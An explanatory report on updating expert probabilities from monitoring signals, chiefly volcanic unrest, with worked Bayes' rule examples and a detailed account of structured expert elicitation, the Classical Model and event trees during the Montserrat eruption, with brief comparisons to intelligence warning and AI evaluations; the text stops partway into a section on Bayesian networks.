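# Expert probabilities updated from monitoring indicators: volcanic crises, intelligence warning and AI evaluations

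## Signals, base rates and conditional probabilities: the background

Experts in several fields have to estimate how likely a rare, harmful event is while the evidence about it is still changing. Volcanologists do this when a quiet volcano becomes restless, and intelligence analysts do it when a hostile state moves its troops. People who assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) do something similar when test results for a new model come out. The process leading to such an event is hidden, whether it is magma moving underground or a decision in a foreign capital. Its outward signs change over days or months, and they often appear without the event following.

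False alarms and missed eruptions can both do serious harm. In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated more than 70,000 people for about four months because of abnormal activity at La Soufrière volcano, which produced some steam explosions and then died down. Phillipson, Sobradelo and Gottsmann (2013), in *Global volcanic unrest in the 21st century*, put the cost at about $300 million at the prices of the time. In 2014 a fairly small steam explosion that nobody had forecast killed nearly 60 people at Ontake in Japan.

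Because these signs are so uncertain, volcanologists mostly speak of forecasts. Poland and Anderson (2020), in *Partly Cloudy With a Chance of Lava Flows*, use "prediction" only for a definite statement of when, where and how a volcano will erupt. A forecast gives probabilities for the different possible outcomes.

### What volcano observatories measure

Magma rising under a volcano breaks rock, gives off gas and pushes the ground outward, and observatories measure all of these effects. Seismometers record individual earthquakes and tremor, a persistent shaking. Instruments on aircraft, satellites and the ground measure gas flux, the tonnes of carbon dioxide or sulphur dioxide that the volcano emits per day. Satellite radar and GPS stations detect deformation, such as swelling of a few centimetres.

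Earthquakes near a volcano may have nothing to do with magma, and even when magma causes them, it may not reach the surface. Early in 2025, more than 28,000 earthquakes struck around the Greek island of Santorini, and at first it was unclear whether the cause was volcanic or ordinary fault movement. The German research centre GEOMAR later reported in *Magma Displacement triggered tens of thousands of Earthquakes* (2025) that the cause was about 300 million cubic metres of magma, which had risen and stopped about four kilometres below the sea floor. Tremor is also ambiguous. *Automated Eruption Forecasting at Frequently Active Volcanoes Using Bayesian Networks* (2022) describes a machine-learning tool trained on nine years of tremor at Whakaari, an island volcano in New Zealand. The tool identified four of the five eruptions in that period and raised 58 false alerts.

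A fall in gas emissions can be as worrying as a rise. Carbon dioxide can be an early sign because it escapes from magma at great depth. Sulphur dioxide tends to appear in quantity later, once rising magma has driven off the groundwater, so the proportions of the gases matter as well as the amounts. Christophersen, Deligne and colleagues (2018) point out in *Bayesian Network Modeling and Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Eruption Forecasting* that a sudden drop in flux has at least two explanations. Something may have blocked the conduit, which is dangerous, or less gas may be leaving the magma in the reservoir, which is probably harmless. A wrong estimate of the wind speed can also produce a false anomaly.

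Deformation can continue for years without an eruption, and much of it has causes other than magma. At Hekla in Iceland, eruptions in 1991 and 2000 suggested that the volcano erupts once the ground has swelled back to a certain level. By the time of Poland and Anderson's review, the ground had swelled past that level without an eruption.

At Mount Spurr in Alaska, all three kinds of signal rose together. In March 2025 the Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Likelihood of Mount Spurr eruption in the next few weeks or months* (2025) reported over 100 earthquakes a week, about 6.5 centimetres of outward ground movement, and a sulphur dioxide flux of about 450 tonnes a day, up from less than 50 in December. It judged an eruption "likely, but not certain" within weeks or months. The observatory lowered that estimate in its *Spurr Information Statement April 17, 2025*, after the swelling had slowed and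 earthquakes had become somewhat less frequent. The March gas readings also turned out to resemble those of 2004–2006, when Spurr did not erupt, and bad weather had prevented any new gas flights since 21 March. On 20 August a *Volcanic Activity Notice* (2025) described the chances of a near-term eruption as "extremely low", because magma had stopped moving toward the surface. This does not prove the March judgement wrong, since likely events sometimes don't happen.

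Volcanic unrest often ends without an eruption, as it did at Spurr. Phillipson and colleagues reviewed reports of unrest at 228 volcanoes between 2000 and mid-2011. About half of the unrest at stratovolcanoes (steep cones) and large calderas ended in eruption. The share was 78% at shield volcanoes, which are broad and gently sloping, though they could establish how long unrest lasted at only nine of these. The true shares may well be lower, because observers are less likely to report unrest that comes to nothing. Volcanoes can also erupt with little warning. Before its large eruption in 2015, Calbuco in Chile showed only a small increase in earthquakes months ahead and minor shaking in the last few hours.

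### What intelligence analysts and AI evaluators observe

In intelligence warning, the hidden process is a decision by people. Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), a textbook based on some 25 years of warning work for the US government, mentions as signs call-ups of reservists, deployments of forces, diplomatic notes, propaganda broadcasts, and even the absence of something. Grabo distinguishes two terms that people often confuse. An *indicator* is a step that an adversary would or might take before attacking, and analysts list these steps in advance. An *indication* is information that the step is actually under way. Similarly, for a volcano, the level of tremor is an indicator, and last night's rise in tremor is an indication. Unlike a volcano, an adversary can hide its preparations or stage false ones.

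An AI capability evaluation measures what a model can do under test conditions. A benchmark gives the model a fixed set of tasks, in a field such as programming or biology, and the score is usually the share it completes. In a controlled trial, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Whether a model's abilities lead to harm also depends on who has the model, what they want to do with it and what safeguards restrict them, so an evaluation score is a loose indicator of harm, as gas flux is of eruption.

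### From a signal to a probability

Before weighing any signal, an analyst needs a *base rate*, which is how often the event happens in a given period, regardless of current signals. Christophersen and colleagues calculate two for Whakaari. Between 1976 and 2000 the volcano had 45 eruptions with effects beyond the crater, or 0.15 a month. If eruptions occur at random at that steady rate, the chance of at least one in a month is 1 − e^(−0.15), about 14%. From 2001 to mid-2018 there were four in 210 months, which gives a monthly chance of about 2%. The first figure is about seven times the second, and choosing between them requires judging whether the earlier episode changed the volcano.

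The probability of an event means little without a *forecast window*, the period within which the event would have to happen. A steady 5% chance per month, for example, is about a 46% chance over a year.

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given that another is known or assumed, and swapping the two can change it substantially. *Global link between deformation and volcanic eruption quantified by satellite imagery* (Biggs, Ebmeier and colleagues, 2014) used 18 years of satellite radar data on 198 volcanoes. Of the 34 that erupted, 25 had deformed, so the probability of deformation given eruption was 74%. But 54 volcanoes had deformed in all, so the probability of eruption given deformation was 25 out of 54, or 46%.

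The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if the event is coming, divided by its probability if the event is not. An observation that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and no diagnostic value, however alarming it looks. Of the volcanoes that erupted, 74% had deformed, compared with 29 of the 164 that did not erupt, or 18%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4. This ratio describes an association over 18 years and includes ground movement during and after eruptions, so it cannot simply be applied to a volcano that starts swelling this month. When Biggs and colleagues counted only deformation that came before any eruption, the share of deforming volcanoes that erupted fell from 46% to 31%.

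Bayes' rule joins these quantities. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it will not:

**odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio**

Christophersen and colleagues illustrate the rule with invented numbers. The chance of an eruption in any month is 5%. A signal, such as a burst of earthquakes, appears in 50% of months with an eruption and 10% of months without one. The odds of an eruption before the signal are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is 50 divided by 10, or 5. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 5 to 19 after the signal, a probability of 5/24, or about 21%.

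Counting months gives the same answer. Of 1,800 months, 90 would have an eruption, and the signal would appear in 45 of those. It would also appear in 171 of the 1,710 months without an eruption. That makes 216 months with the signal, 45 of which have an eruption. An eruption is about four times as likely once the signal is seen, but it still probably won't happen, because months without eruptions are far more common.

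The updated probability depends heavily on the base rate. With the same likelihood ratio of 5, Whakaari's older rate of 14% would rise to about 45%, but its newer rate of 2% would rise to only about 9%. The absence of a signal also changes the probability. In this example, the signal is absent in half of the months with an eruption and 90% of the months without one, so its absence lowers the probability of an eruption from 5% to just under 3%.

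### Signals with a common cause

Suppose that gas and deformation have the same record as earthquakes, 50% and 10%, and that all three signals appear. If the signals are independent, the analyst can multiply the odds by 5 three times, which gives 125 to 19, or a probability of about 87%.

Independence here means that seeing one signal does not change the probability of the others, either among months with an eruption or among months without one. Volcanic signals can easily fail this condition, because one body of magma can produce all of them whether or not it reaches the surface.

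Suppose instead that every eruption requires an intrusion of magma and that the signals respond only to the intrusion. Magma intrudes and erupts in 90 of the 1,800 months, and intrudes and stalls in 190. The other 1,520 months are quiet. Each signal appears in half of the months with an intrusion and in 5% of the quiet months. Each one therefore still appears in half of the eruption months and in 171 of the 1,710 others, as before. But all three together now appear in about 11 eruption months and about 24 months with a stalled intrusion, so the probability of eruption when all three appear is 32%.

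| Signals observed | Probability of eruption if the signals are independent | Probability if all of them come from an intrusion that may stall |
|---|---|---|
| None checked yet | 5% | 5% |
| One | 21% | 21% |
| Two | 57% | 30% |
| Three | 87% | 32% |

The second and third signals add little because, like the first, they are mostly evidence that magma has moved. Multiplying by 5 for each signal therefore counts the same evidence three times. Even a hundred such signals could not raise the probability of an eruption above 32%, the share of intrusions that erupt.

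An indicator that separates a rising intrusion from a stalled one would help at that stage. At Spurr, the Alaska Volcano Observatory took the gas readings of March 2025 as confirmation that magma had intruded. It then listed the further changes it expected before an eruption, including sustained tremor and melting snow and ice. In 1992, such changes appeared about three weeks before the eruption.

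The same mistake is possible wherever signals share a source. If three reports of a mobilisation all come from one informant, they amount to one indication. High scores on three programming benchmarks may likewise reflect a single improvement in the model.

### Two ways of updating

When a new signal arrives, a panel can revise its probability by asking its experts directly how likely an eruption is within a set number of days, given everything they now know. In New Zealand's volcano monitoring group, each member emails a moderator a best guess, a minimum and a maximum for a set window, usually 91 days or, when unrest is greater, 28 days. The group's result helps determine when staff may visit the volcano. Some panels at other volcanoes give more weight to experts who have done better on test questions.

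The alternative is to ask experts about the signals in advance. Christophersen and colleagues ask how probable unusual seismicity is if an eruption follows, and how probable it is if none does. These two probabilities need not add up to 100%. Once the experts have also settled on a base rate, Bayes' rule gives the new probability as each observation comes in. Christophersen and colleagues based their pilot network of linked variables for Whakaari on this idea.

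Asking experts for a new probability lets them consider a signal that nobody foresaw and allow for a common cause without quantifying it. But their answer doesn't show whether they allowed for it. An expert who moves from 5% to 60% may have treated three signs of the same magma as independent evidence. If experts state likelihoods in advance, a colleague can find and dispute the exact number that produced the jump, and the experts choose those numbers before a crisis puts them under pressure. But the calculation covers only the listed signals, and its accuracy depends on the assumptions about how they are linked.

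Those assumptions also determine how much the experts have to estimate. For ten yes-or-no signals, they would have to give 1,024 answers in advance to cover the probability of eruption under every possible combination. They could instead estimate how probable each signal is with and without an eruption, which takes 20 answers plus the base rate, but this is enough only if the signals are independent in the sense above. Where signals share a cause, the experts also have to describe that cause and estimate how often it ends in an eruption.

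## The Montserrat panel: weighting experts and asking them again

Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean, was the first place where scientists used structured elicitation during a volcanic emergency. Structured elicitation is a fixed, recorded procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probabilities. The risk specialists Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo had proposed it for volcanoes in 1994. They had in mind the public quarrels among scientists during the 1976 Guadeloupe crisis. They recommended the Classical Model, which gives more weight to experts who do better on questions with known answers. Roger Cooke and colleagues at Delft University of Technology had developed the model for the European Space Agency.

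In July 1995, after 400 years of quiet, the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat produced several steam explosions. The volcano occupies about a third of the island, which covers only 80 square kilometres and was home to some 12,000 people. From November, stiff lava piled up into a dome at the summit. A dome can collapse or explode and send out pyroclastic flows, fast avalanches of hot gas and ash that kill nearly everyone in their path.

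*Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) describes a monitoring team whose membership kept changing and whose members disagreed widely about what the volcano would do next. The authorities would have preferred a consensus, but elicitation gave them a pooled probability even when the scientists disagreed. Each scientist answered semi-confidentially, and local technicians took part alongside visiting specialists. Aspinall thinks the views of technicians and junior scientists would have counted for little in a traditional hierarchy.

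### From seed questions to weights

Experts in a Classical Model study answer two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones the authorities care about, and nobody knows the answers yet. The seed questions come from the same field, but the analyst knows the answers or soon will.

For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first number, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, to which the expert gives probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

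The analyst then counts how many true answers fell into each interval. If *p* stands for the four stated probabilities and *s* for the four observed shares, the gap between them is the relative information:

**I(s, p) = sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals**

The gap is zero if the shares match the probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. The analyst multiplies the gap by twice the number of seed questions and compares the result to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. This gives the calibration score, roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

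With 20 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect one true answer in the lowest interval, nine in each of the middle two and one in the highest. The scores for this and three other results are:

| True answers in the four intervals | I(s, p) | 2 × 20 × I(s, p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.044 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.105 | 4.2 | 0.24 |
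| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.511 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |

The second expert had four answers outside their 90% ranges instead of the expected two, which could easily be bad luck. The third expert's ranges were, if anything, too wide. The last expert had ten answers outside their ranges, which were almost certainly too narrow or in the wrong place.

Calibration alone would reward experts who know little and admit it with very wide ranges. The second measure, the information score, therefore rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers every expert's numbers and the true answer, and usually adds 10% at each end. The score for that question measures how much more concentrated the expert's probabilities are than an even spread over the range. If the range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 has spread the probability evenly and scores 0. Answers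 of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15, and 45, 50 and 55 score about 1.76. The expert's information score is the average over all the questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the information score. If the first expert in the table has an information score of 1, the second 2 and the last 3, their weights are in the proportions 1, 1.24 and 0.0004. The second expert has the most influence because narrower ranges more than make up for slightly worse calibration. The last expert has almost none, despite giving the narrowest ranges. Aspinall notes that in a typical study of this size, calibration scores can differ by a factor of more than 10,000, but information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of three.

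Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get a weight of zero. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, explains that the cut-off is needed to ensure that experts maximise their long-run expected score only by stating what they really believe. This requirement does not determine where the cut-off should be, so the software tries different values, treats each pooled answer as if it came from one more expert, and chooses the value at which that expert scores best on the seed questions. Even good experts can get no weight if others already cover what they would add.

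The pooled answer is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their quantiles instead can give a very different result. Suppose one expert is confident that a value lies between 10 and 20, and another that it lies between 80 and 90. Averaging the quantiles gives a confident range of 45 to 55, which neither expert believes, while averaging the distributions keeps both original ranges as possibilities. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that in 18 of 33 studies, averaging quantiles gave answers so overconfident that a statistical test would reject them at the 5% level.

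The choice of weights can greatly change the pooled estimate. *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013), a set of summer school slides, describes a claim for reparations after the first Gulf War, for which experts estimated the number of deaths in Kuwait. Their six best estimates ranged from 13 to 2,874. Equal weights gave a pooled estimate of 82 deaths, with a 90% range of 18 to 400, while performance weights gave 35, with a range of 16 to 54. The United Nations commission that heard the claim refused to admit either kind of estimate, on the grounds that it was "not actual data".

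### The weights on Montserrat

On Montserrat, the analysts drew up a small set of seed questions somewhat hastily in the first weeks of the crisis. They wanted to test judgement about volcanic hazards more than scientific knowledge. One question concerned the percentage of deaths at volcanoes worldwide that pyroclastic flows had caused, and another concerned the published cost of a well-known evacuation. Over roughly the next ten years, more than 70 scientists and technical staff worked at the observatory, and nearly all of them answered these questions.

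According to Aspinall, the highest weight in this group was 48,000 times the lowest. Few panels would accept such a large gap based on a short quiz. The analyst can narrow it by lowering the *power* of the test, which means calculating the calibration score as if there had been fewer seed questions. The ratio fell to 174 to 1 at half power and to 27 to 1 at about a third of full power.

The table above shows why the effect is so large. At full power, the best expert's calibration score is about 7,000 times that of the expert with five answers in each interval. At one-third power, the weaker expert's score rises from 0.0001 to about 0.08 and the ratio falls to about 13 to 1, because lower power gives the same answers less weight as evidence.

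Lowering the power gives more weight to experts with poor scores, and their extreme values widen the pooled range. Aspinall accepts this as a cautious picture of how much the group disagrees. He also writes that the reduced spread of weights is often more "tolerable to the stakeholders". The weights on Montserrat therefore depended partly on measured performance and partly on negotiation. In a study of dam safety in Britain, Aspinall and a colleague similarly agreed with the study's owners that no expert should have more than 100 times the weight of another.

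A statistical reason for lowering the power appeared much later. The chi-squared test assumes that the seed questions are independent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that the questions often share a cause, as when several concern the same indicator in different years. If that indicator behaved unusually, its true values can all fall into the same interval, and a well-calibrated expert will look incompetent because of a single surprise. Treating such questions as independent is the same mistake as counting three signs of one magma intrusion as three pieces of evidence.

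In Calleo's simulations, the usual test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Calleo also showed that the simplest correction is mathematically the same as lowering the power. A power of one third is right if three seed questions carry about as much information as one independent question. In three social science studies that Calleo examined, 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, which corresponds to a power of about 0.6. The reduction on Montserrat was larger and was not based on an estimate of dependence. But some reduction was probably right, because questions about volcanic deaths and evacuations may well have shared causes too.

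### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

The obvious alternative is to give every expert the same weight. This requires no seed questions and avoids offending anyone. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that it also avoids the uncertainty involved in choosing weights.

The first reason to weight experts is that many of them do badly. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. In their cross-validation paper, they add that the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. Equal weighting gives both experts the same influence, but it often does reasonably well because averaging the distributions of experts who are overconfident in different directions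 produces a wide range.

Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens compared the two approaches in 45 studies completed by 2006, and performance weights scored higher in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises two objections to that result. The comparison scored each approach by multiplying calibration by information, the same formula used to set the performance weights. It also reused the seed questions from which those weights were calculated, so it could not show whether the weights would work on new questions.

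The natural remedy is to test the weights on questions that weren't used to set them. The true answers to target questions rarely become known, so researchers hold back some of the seed questions instead. Robert Clemen tried this first, leaving out one question at a time in 14 studies. Performance weights did better in nine, which could easily happen by chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng extended the test to 28 studies and then 40, and found that performance weights did worse on new questions than on the ones used to set them. Cooke replied that many of Lin and Cheng's figures were very different from the published ones, and that six of their first 28 studies could not be matched with certainty to any in the database.

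Colson and Cooke then tested the 33 studies done between 2006 and early 2015. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions, scored the pooled answers on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would be about 0.001.

On the questions held back, the performance-weighted answers had only about 75% of the statistical accuracy of the equally weighted ones. They scored higher overall because they were about twice as informative, and the overall score multiplies the two measures. Someone choosing between two designs for a dam may gladly accept slightly worse calibration for a much narrower range, but an official deciding whether people may sleep below a volcano has more to fear from an outcome outside the range. The test was also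 weak for any single study, because each study had between 7 and 17 seed questions, and a fifth of that is only one to three.

Performance weighting has another advantage besides narrower ranges. In an earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, the performance-weighted median was closer to the true value than the equally weighted median in 74% of 75 million cases. Those cases came from reshuffling the same few dozen studies, so they provide far less evidence than 75 million independent cases would.

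In one of the disputed comparisons, Franco Flandoli and colleagues used an elicitation about Vesuvius, with eight seed questions to set the weights and eight to test them. They found that performance weights and equal weights did about equally well, scoring 0.377 and 0.365. Cooke reports that their code contained errors, but in Cooke's corrected figures performance weights do worse than equal weights, at 0.231 against 0.380. This is a single study, and performance weights still did better in the other one that Cooke rechecked.

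Critics have also objected that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, meaning one that always rewards experts for stating their true beliefs. Cooke's proof that the score rewards honesty holds only in the long run, as the number of questions grows, so it gives less assurance for a panel that answers only a handful.

None of these tests included Montserrat. Colson and Cooke left its data out because the same people sat on panel after panel, and their method treats panels as independent. So the evidence that performance weights help comes from other subjects, and using them on Montserrat assumes that people who judge past death tolls well will also judge the next eruption well. Aspinall concedes that such scoring is harder to justify for volcanic hazards than in a more precise field such as meteorology. On this evidence, moderate weights seem a sensible compromise because they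 limit the influence of plainly overconfident experts without ignoring most of the team because of a small quiz.

### The first event tree and its revisions

The Montserrat team recorded many of its probabilities on an event tree, a branching diagram of successive events with a probability on each branch. The probability of a final outcome is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. For example, if magma has a 50% chance of reaching the surface, a 40% chance of then exploding, and a 20% chance of then sending flows toward a town, the town's risk from that path is 4%.

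Aspinall reproduces a simplified tree with probabilities from three dates. The first elicitations took place in August and September 1995, when the volcano had produced steam but no lava. The scientists had to judge whether magma was causing the unrest, and whether it would first appear as a dome or in an explosion. The tree's branches ended with pyroclastic flows in different parts of the island.

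By the first revision, on 30 March 1996, the dome had been growing for more than four months. The outcomes at the early branches were known, and the tree continued from the branch the volcano had taken. The questions were now whether dome growth would continue, whether a large explosion would follow, and whether flows would stay in the uninhabited Tar River valley or reach the north and west. The team revised the probabilities again on 27 August.

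Three weeks later, on 17 September 1996, the volcano exploded. In its *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1997), the Montserrat Volcano Observatory recalled that early assessments had put the probability of a significant explosive eruption at 10%. The explosion does not discredit that figure. The observatory also admitted that its scientists had not recognised the build-up to the explosion while it was happening, which is more troubling because asking experts again helps only if they notice that something has changed.

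The same overview gives a clear example of a probability falling as the signals changed. In October 1996 the Galways Wall, a part of the crater rim that held back the dome, began to crack and crumble. A sudden failure could have released a sideways blast. The scientists judged slow crumbling the most likely outcome for the next three months, which is what happened. In November they estimated the probability of a catastrophic failure. When 15 scientists, five in Britain and ten on the island, answered again in March 1997, the figure was significantly lower. By then, much of the upper wall had come down piece by piece.

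The overview still described the wall as a threat, and the dome was growing right beside it. *Volcanic Hazard Assessment for an Eruption Hiatus, or Post-eruption Unrest Context* (2020) recounts that on 26 December 1997 a retaining crater wall, weakened by hot, acidic fluids, gave way in a large avalanche and part of the dome collapsed with it. This happened nine months after the March elicitation, so it doesn't show that the scientists were wrong to lower their estimate, only that a reassuring estimate is of little use once its forecast window has passed.

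The observatory called elicitation "experimental" and treated the results as only part of what the chief scientist used to advise the authorities. It attributed the wide disagreement about explosions partly to "teething problems" and partly to real ignorance of what makes such a volcano explode. The scientists' estimates of how long the eruption would last averaged 2.4 years, with an upper end of about 50, and the observatory warned against taking the average as a prediction. The dome went on growing, with long pauses, until February 2010.

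### The risk panel and the advisory committee

On 25 June 1997 a pyroclastic flow killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone. That December, after another series of violent explosions, a Risk Assessment Panel made the first comprehensive assessment of the danger to the population. A Scientific Advisory Committee appointed by the British government replaced the panel in 2003 and usually met every six months.

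In *Risk assessment case history*, Aspinall and Wadge (2015) describe how the committee worked. Both took part in the assessments. The members reviewed the observatory's latest data, records of similar volcanoes and computer models of hazards such as pyroclastic flows. They gave probabilities for 10 to 30 scenarios, such as a large dome collapse or a sideways blast, usually for the following year. More scenarios would have covered more possibilities, but the members found the process burdensome as well as stimulating. The software used the Classical Model to combine their answers.

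Aspinall gives a typical example of the questions' unusual wording: given current conditions, what is the probability that the *first* significant development within the next year will be a resumption of lava extrusion? In the example he shows, the committee's median answer was 34.1%, with a range from 6.3% to 66.1%. A return of lava would not count if an explosion came first, so this is not the probability that lava will return within the year.

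The word "first" is there because the committee's probabilities hold for a year or until the next significant event, whichever is sooner. After an explosion or a large collapse, the conditions the experts had in mind no longer exist, so they have to assess the hazards again.

This rule stops officials from relying on a probability after events at the volcano have made it out of date. It is less helpful when conditions change gradually. A slow rise in gas or earthquakes may alter the chances as much as a small explosion would, but there is no obvious moment when the old assessment lapses. Someone must also decide which events are significant. The rule also makes accuracy harder to check later, because an event can void a forecast halfway through its year. Aspinall lists how to define forecasts "that can't drop dead" as an unsolved problem.

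The committee used the same method to calculate risk from 1997 onward. Aspinall and Wadge explain that a major change in the models or assumptions could have shifted the results on its own and confused officials and the public. With a constant method, a difference between two assessments is more likely to reflect a change in the volcano, or at least in the experts' view of it.

### From event probabilities to risk

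The committee combined its probabilities with estimates of where flows would go, how many people would be there, and how likely they would be to die, because residents cannot judge their danger from the chance of a dome collapse alone. Most of these quantities were uncertain, so the analysts used Monte Carlo simulation. A computer simulates the coming year many thousands of times, drawing each uncertain quantity at random from its range, and counts the deaths in each simulated year.

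The results took two main forms. *Individual risk* is the annual probability that the volcano will kill a person who lives in a given area. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large collapse has a 10% chance of happening in a year, that 2% of such collapses would reach a certain village, and that a resident is at home half the time. A pyroclastic flow is almost always fatal, so the resident's risk is 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 in 1,000. The committee compared such figures with the risks of everyday hazards and occupations, which Aspinall and Wadge write was popular with the authorities.

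*Societal risk* is the probability that at least a given number of people will die, plotted as a curve across different numbers of deaths. It can make visible a danger that is easy to miss in individual risk, since a small chance of killing 100 people at once may add little to each person's risk. Aspinall shows how these curves shifted between December 1997 and December 1999 with changes in conditions at the volcano or, in his stricter wording, in the scientists' perceptions of those conditions. Later curves compared the existing exclusion zone with a larger one, so officials could see how much risk they would remove by moving the boundary.

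Asking for numbers makes such a calculation possible, since a word like "unlikely" can't be used in one. But the final figure includes the uncertainty from every step, including the very wide ranges that the experts gave for the events themselves. The authorities also couldn't use the calculation to decide how much risk to accept. Montserrat had no agreed limit, and Aspinall and Wadge knew of none at any other volcano.

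### Separating the committee from the observatory

The observatory's staff watched the volcano every day, gave immediate advice and recommended changes to the hazard level, which determined access to different zones. The committee assessed the longer-term risk. Aspinall and Wadge say this division may seem unusual but believe it worked well because the committee brought in independent experts with long experience and time for deeper analysis.

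The committee's independence was limited because it relied on the observatory's data, so an error in the measurements could mislead both bodies. The division also made it hard to tell whether the committee's probabilities changed anything. The authorities gave the committee no formal account of why they moved zone boundaries. Aspinall and Wadge can link few if any of those decisions to specific advice from the committee, although most were consistent with the risk it had assessed. They point out that several later flows travelled toward populated areas and could easily have caused deaths without the access restrictions. Nobody had died from the volcano between June 1997 and the time they wrote. They credit risk-informed measures for this, and the committee's forecasts mostly beat an uninformed baseline, but the observatory's daily advice must have played a large part too.

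### A long quiet, reassessed every year

No lava has reached the surface since February 2010, but the ground is still swelling slowly, gas is escaping and small earthquakes continue. The committee now has to judge whether the eruption is over, which is a different problem from judging whether it will escalate.

*Volcanic Hazard Assessment for an Eruption Hiatus*, a study prepared under the committee's auspices, shows how much a long quiet period can change an estimate. Between 1995 and 2012 the volcano produced between about 30 and 260 pyroclastic flows a year, depending on the phase. Averaging in the quiet years from 2013 to 2020 lowers the smaller figure to about 17. But if flows came at random at that rate, seven years without one would be practically impossible. Such a gap is plausible only if the rate is about 0.2 a year or less, and even at 0.2 its probability is only about 25%.

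The study therefore allows that the eruption may have ended or may be continuing with very rare flows. A higher assumed rate makes a flow more likely if the eruption is continuing, but also makes the long absence of flows stronger evidence that it has ended. Because these effects oppose each other, the probability of a flow in the coming years is highest at some intermediate rate. The researchers can use that maximum probability as an upper limit without knowing the true rate.

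The committee now meets once a year with funding from the British Foreign Office, according to COMET's *Montserrat Volcano Observatory*. The local news site Discover Montserrat has reported the committee's recent findings in *Increased Volcanic Activity Unlikely in the Coming Year, Says Scientific Advisory Committee* (2022), *Increased "Unrest" at Soufrière Hills Volcano, Says SAC Report* (2023), *Soufrière Hills Volcano Remains Low, Says Preliminary SAC 29 Report* (2024) and *Preliminary Statement on the Soufrière Hills Volcano from SAC 30* (2025). The volcano-tectonic earthquakes in the table below come from breaking rock, while low-frequency earthquakes often come from moving fluids.

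| Assessment | Signals in the preceding year | Committee's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | About nine volcano-tectonic earthquakes a week; sulphur dioxide about 400 tonnes a day; swelling at the same rate as before | Chance of explosions or pyroclastic flows within a year "remains low" |
| November 2023 | More volcano-tectonic earthquakes; a measurable increase in unrest | Chance within a year "remains low" |
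| November 2024 | Volcano-tectonic earthquakes still frequent, and a few in new places; more low-frequency earthquakes; slower swelling | No sign of an impending restart |
| November 2025 | Both kinds of earthquake still frequent; slower swelling; sulphur dioxide about 300 tonnes a day; cooling gas vents | Flows or explosions reaching the lower flanks "highly unlikely" without warning signs |

The signals changed from year to year, sometimes in opposite directions. In 2024 the earthquakes increased while the swelling slowed. The committee's explanation also changed. In 2022 it thought magma and gas were still arriving from depth. In 2025 it still favoured pressure in the magma reservoir as the explanation, but took the slower swelling as a sign that the deeper processes were weakening.

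The modest fall in gas in 2025 was ambiguous, as such falls often are, and so was the cooling of the vents. At other volcanoes, cooling has sometimes sealed the paths gas escapes through and led to steam explosions without warning. The committee thought such explosions would probably affect only the upper slopes.

These short public statements give the judgement in words, so a chance that "remains low" could have doubled or stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, when the earthquakes increased. The committee's full reports contain the technical analysis. But the Classical Model weights experts rather than signals, so even a pooled probability would not show how much the earthquakes had raised it or the slower swelling had lowered it.

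## Bayesian networks: stating in advance what each signal would mean

In a Bayesian network, experts state in advance how likely each signal would be under each hypothesis, so they can trace how much each signal raised or lowered a probability. Volcanologists have tried this on Guadeloupe, Santorini, Montserrat and Whakaari.

### How a network works

A network is a diagram of *nodes* joined by arrows. Each node is a variable with a fixed list of states, such as tremor, which is either present or absent. An arrow from one node (the parent) to another (the child) means that the parent directly influences the child. Some nodes are observable, like gas flux, and others are hidden, like the movement of magma. One node represents the forecast question, usually whether the volcano will erupt within a given period.

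A node without parents needs only a base rate. Every other node has a *conditional probability table*, which gives the probability of each of the node's states for every combination of its parents' states.

The invented volcano whose intrusions may stall makes a simple network. Magma intrudes in 16% of months, and 32% of intrusions erupt. Arrows run from the hidden node, intrusion, to eruption and to three signals: earthquakes, gas and deformation. Each signal has the same table:

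| | Magma has intruded | No intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Signal present | 50% | 5% |
| Signal absent | 50% | 95% |

Suppose earthquakes begin. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an intrusion rises from 16% to 65%, which changes the probabilities at every other node. The probability of an eruption rises from 5% to 21%. The probability of a gas signal rises from 12% to 34%, even though nobody has measured the gas yet, because an intrusion would also cause one. If a gas flight then finds nothing unusual, the probability of an intrusion falls to 49% and that of an eruption to 16%.

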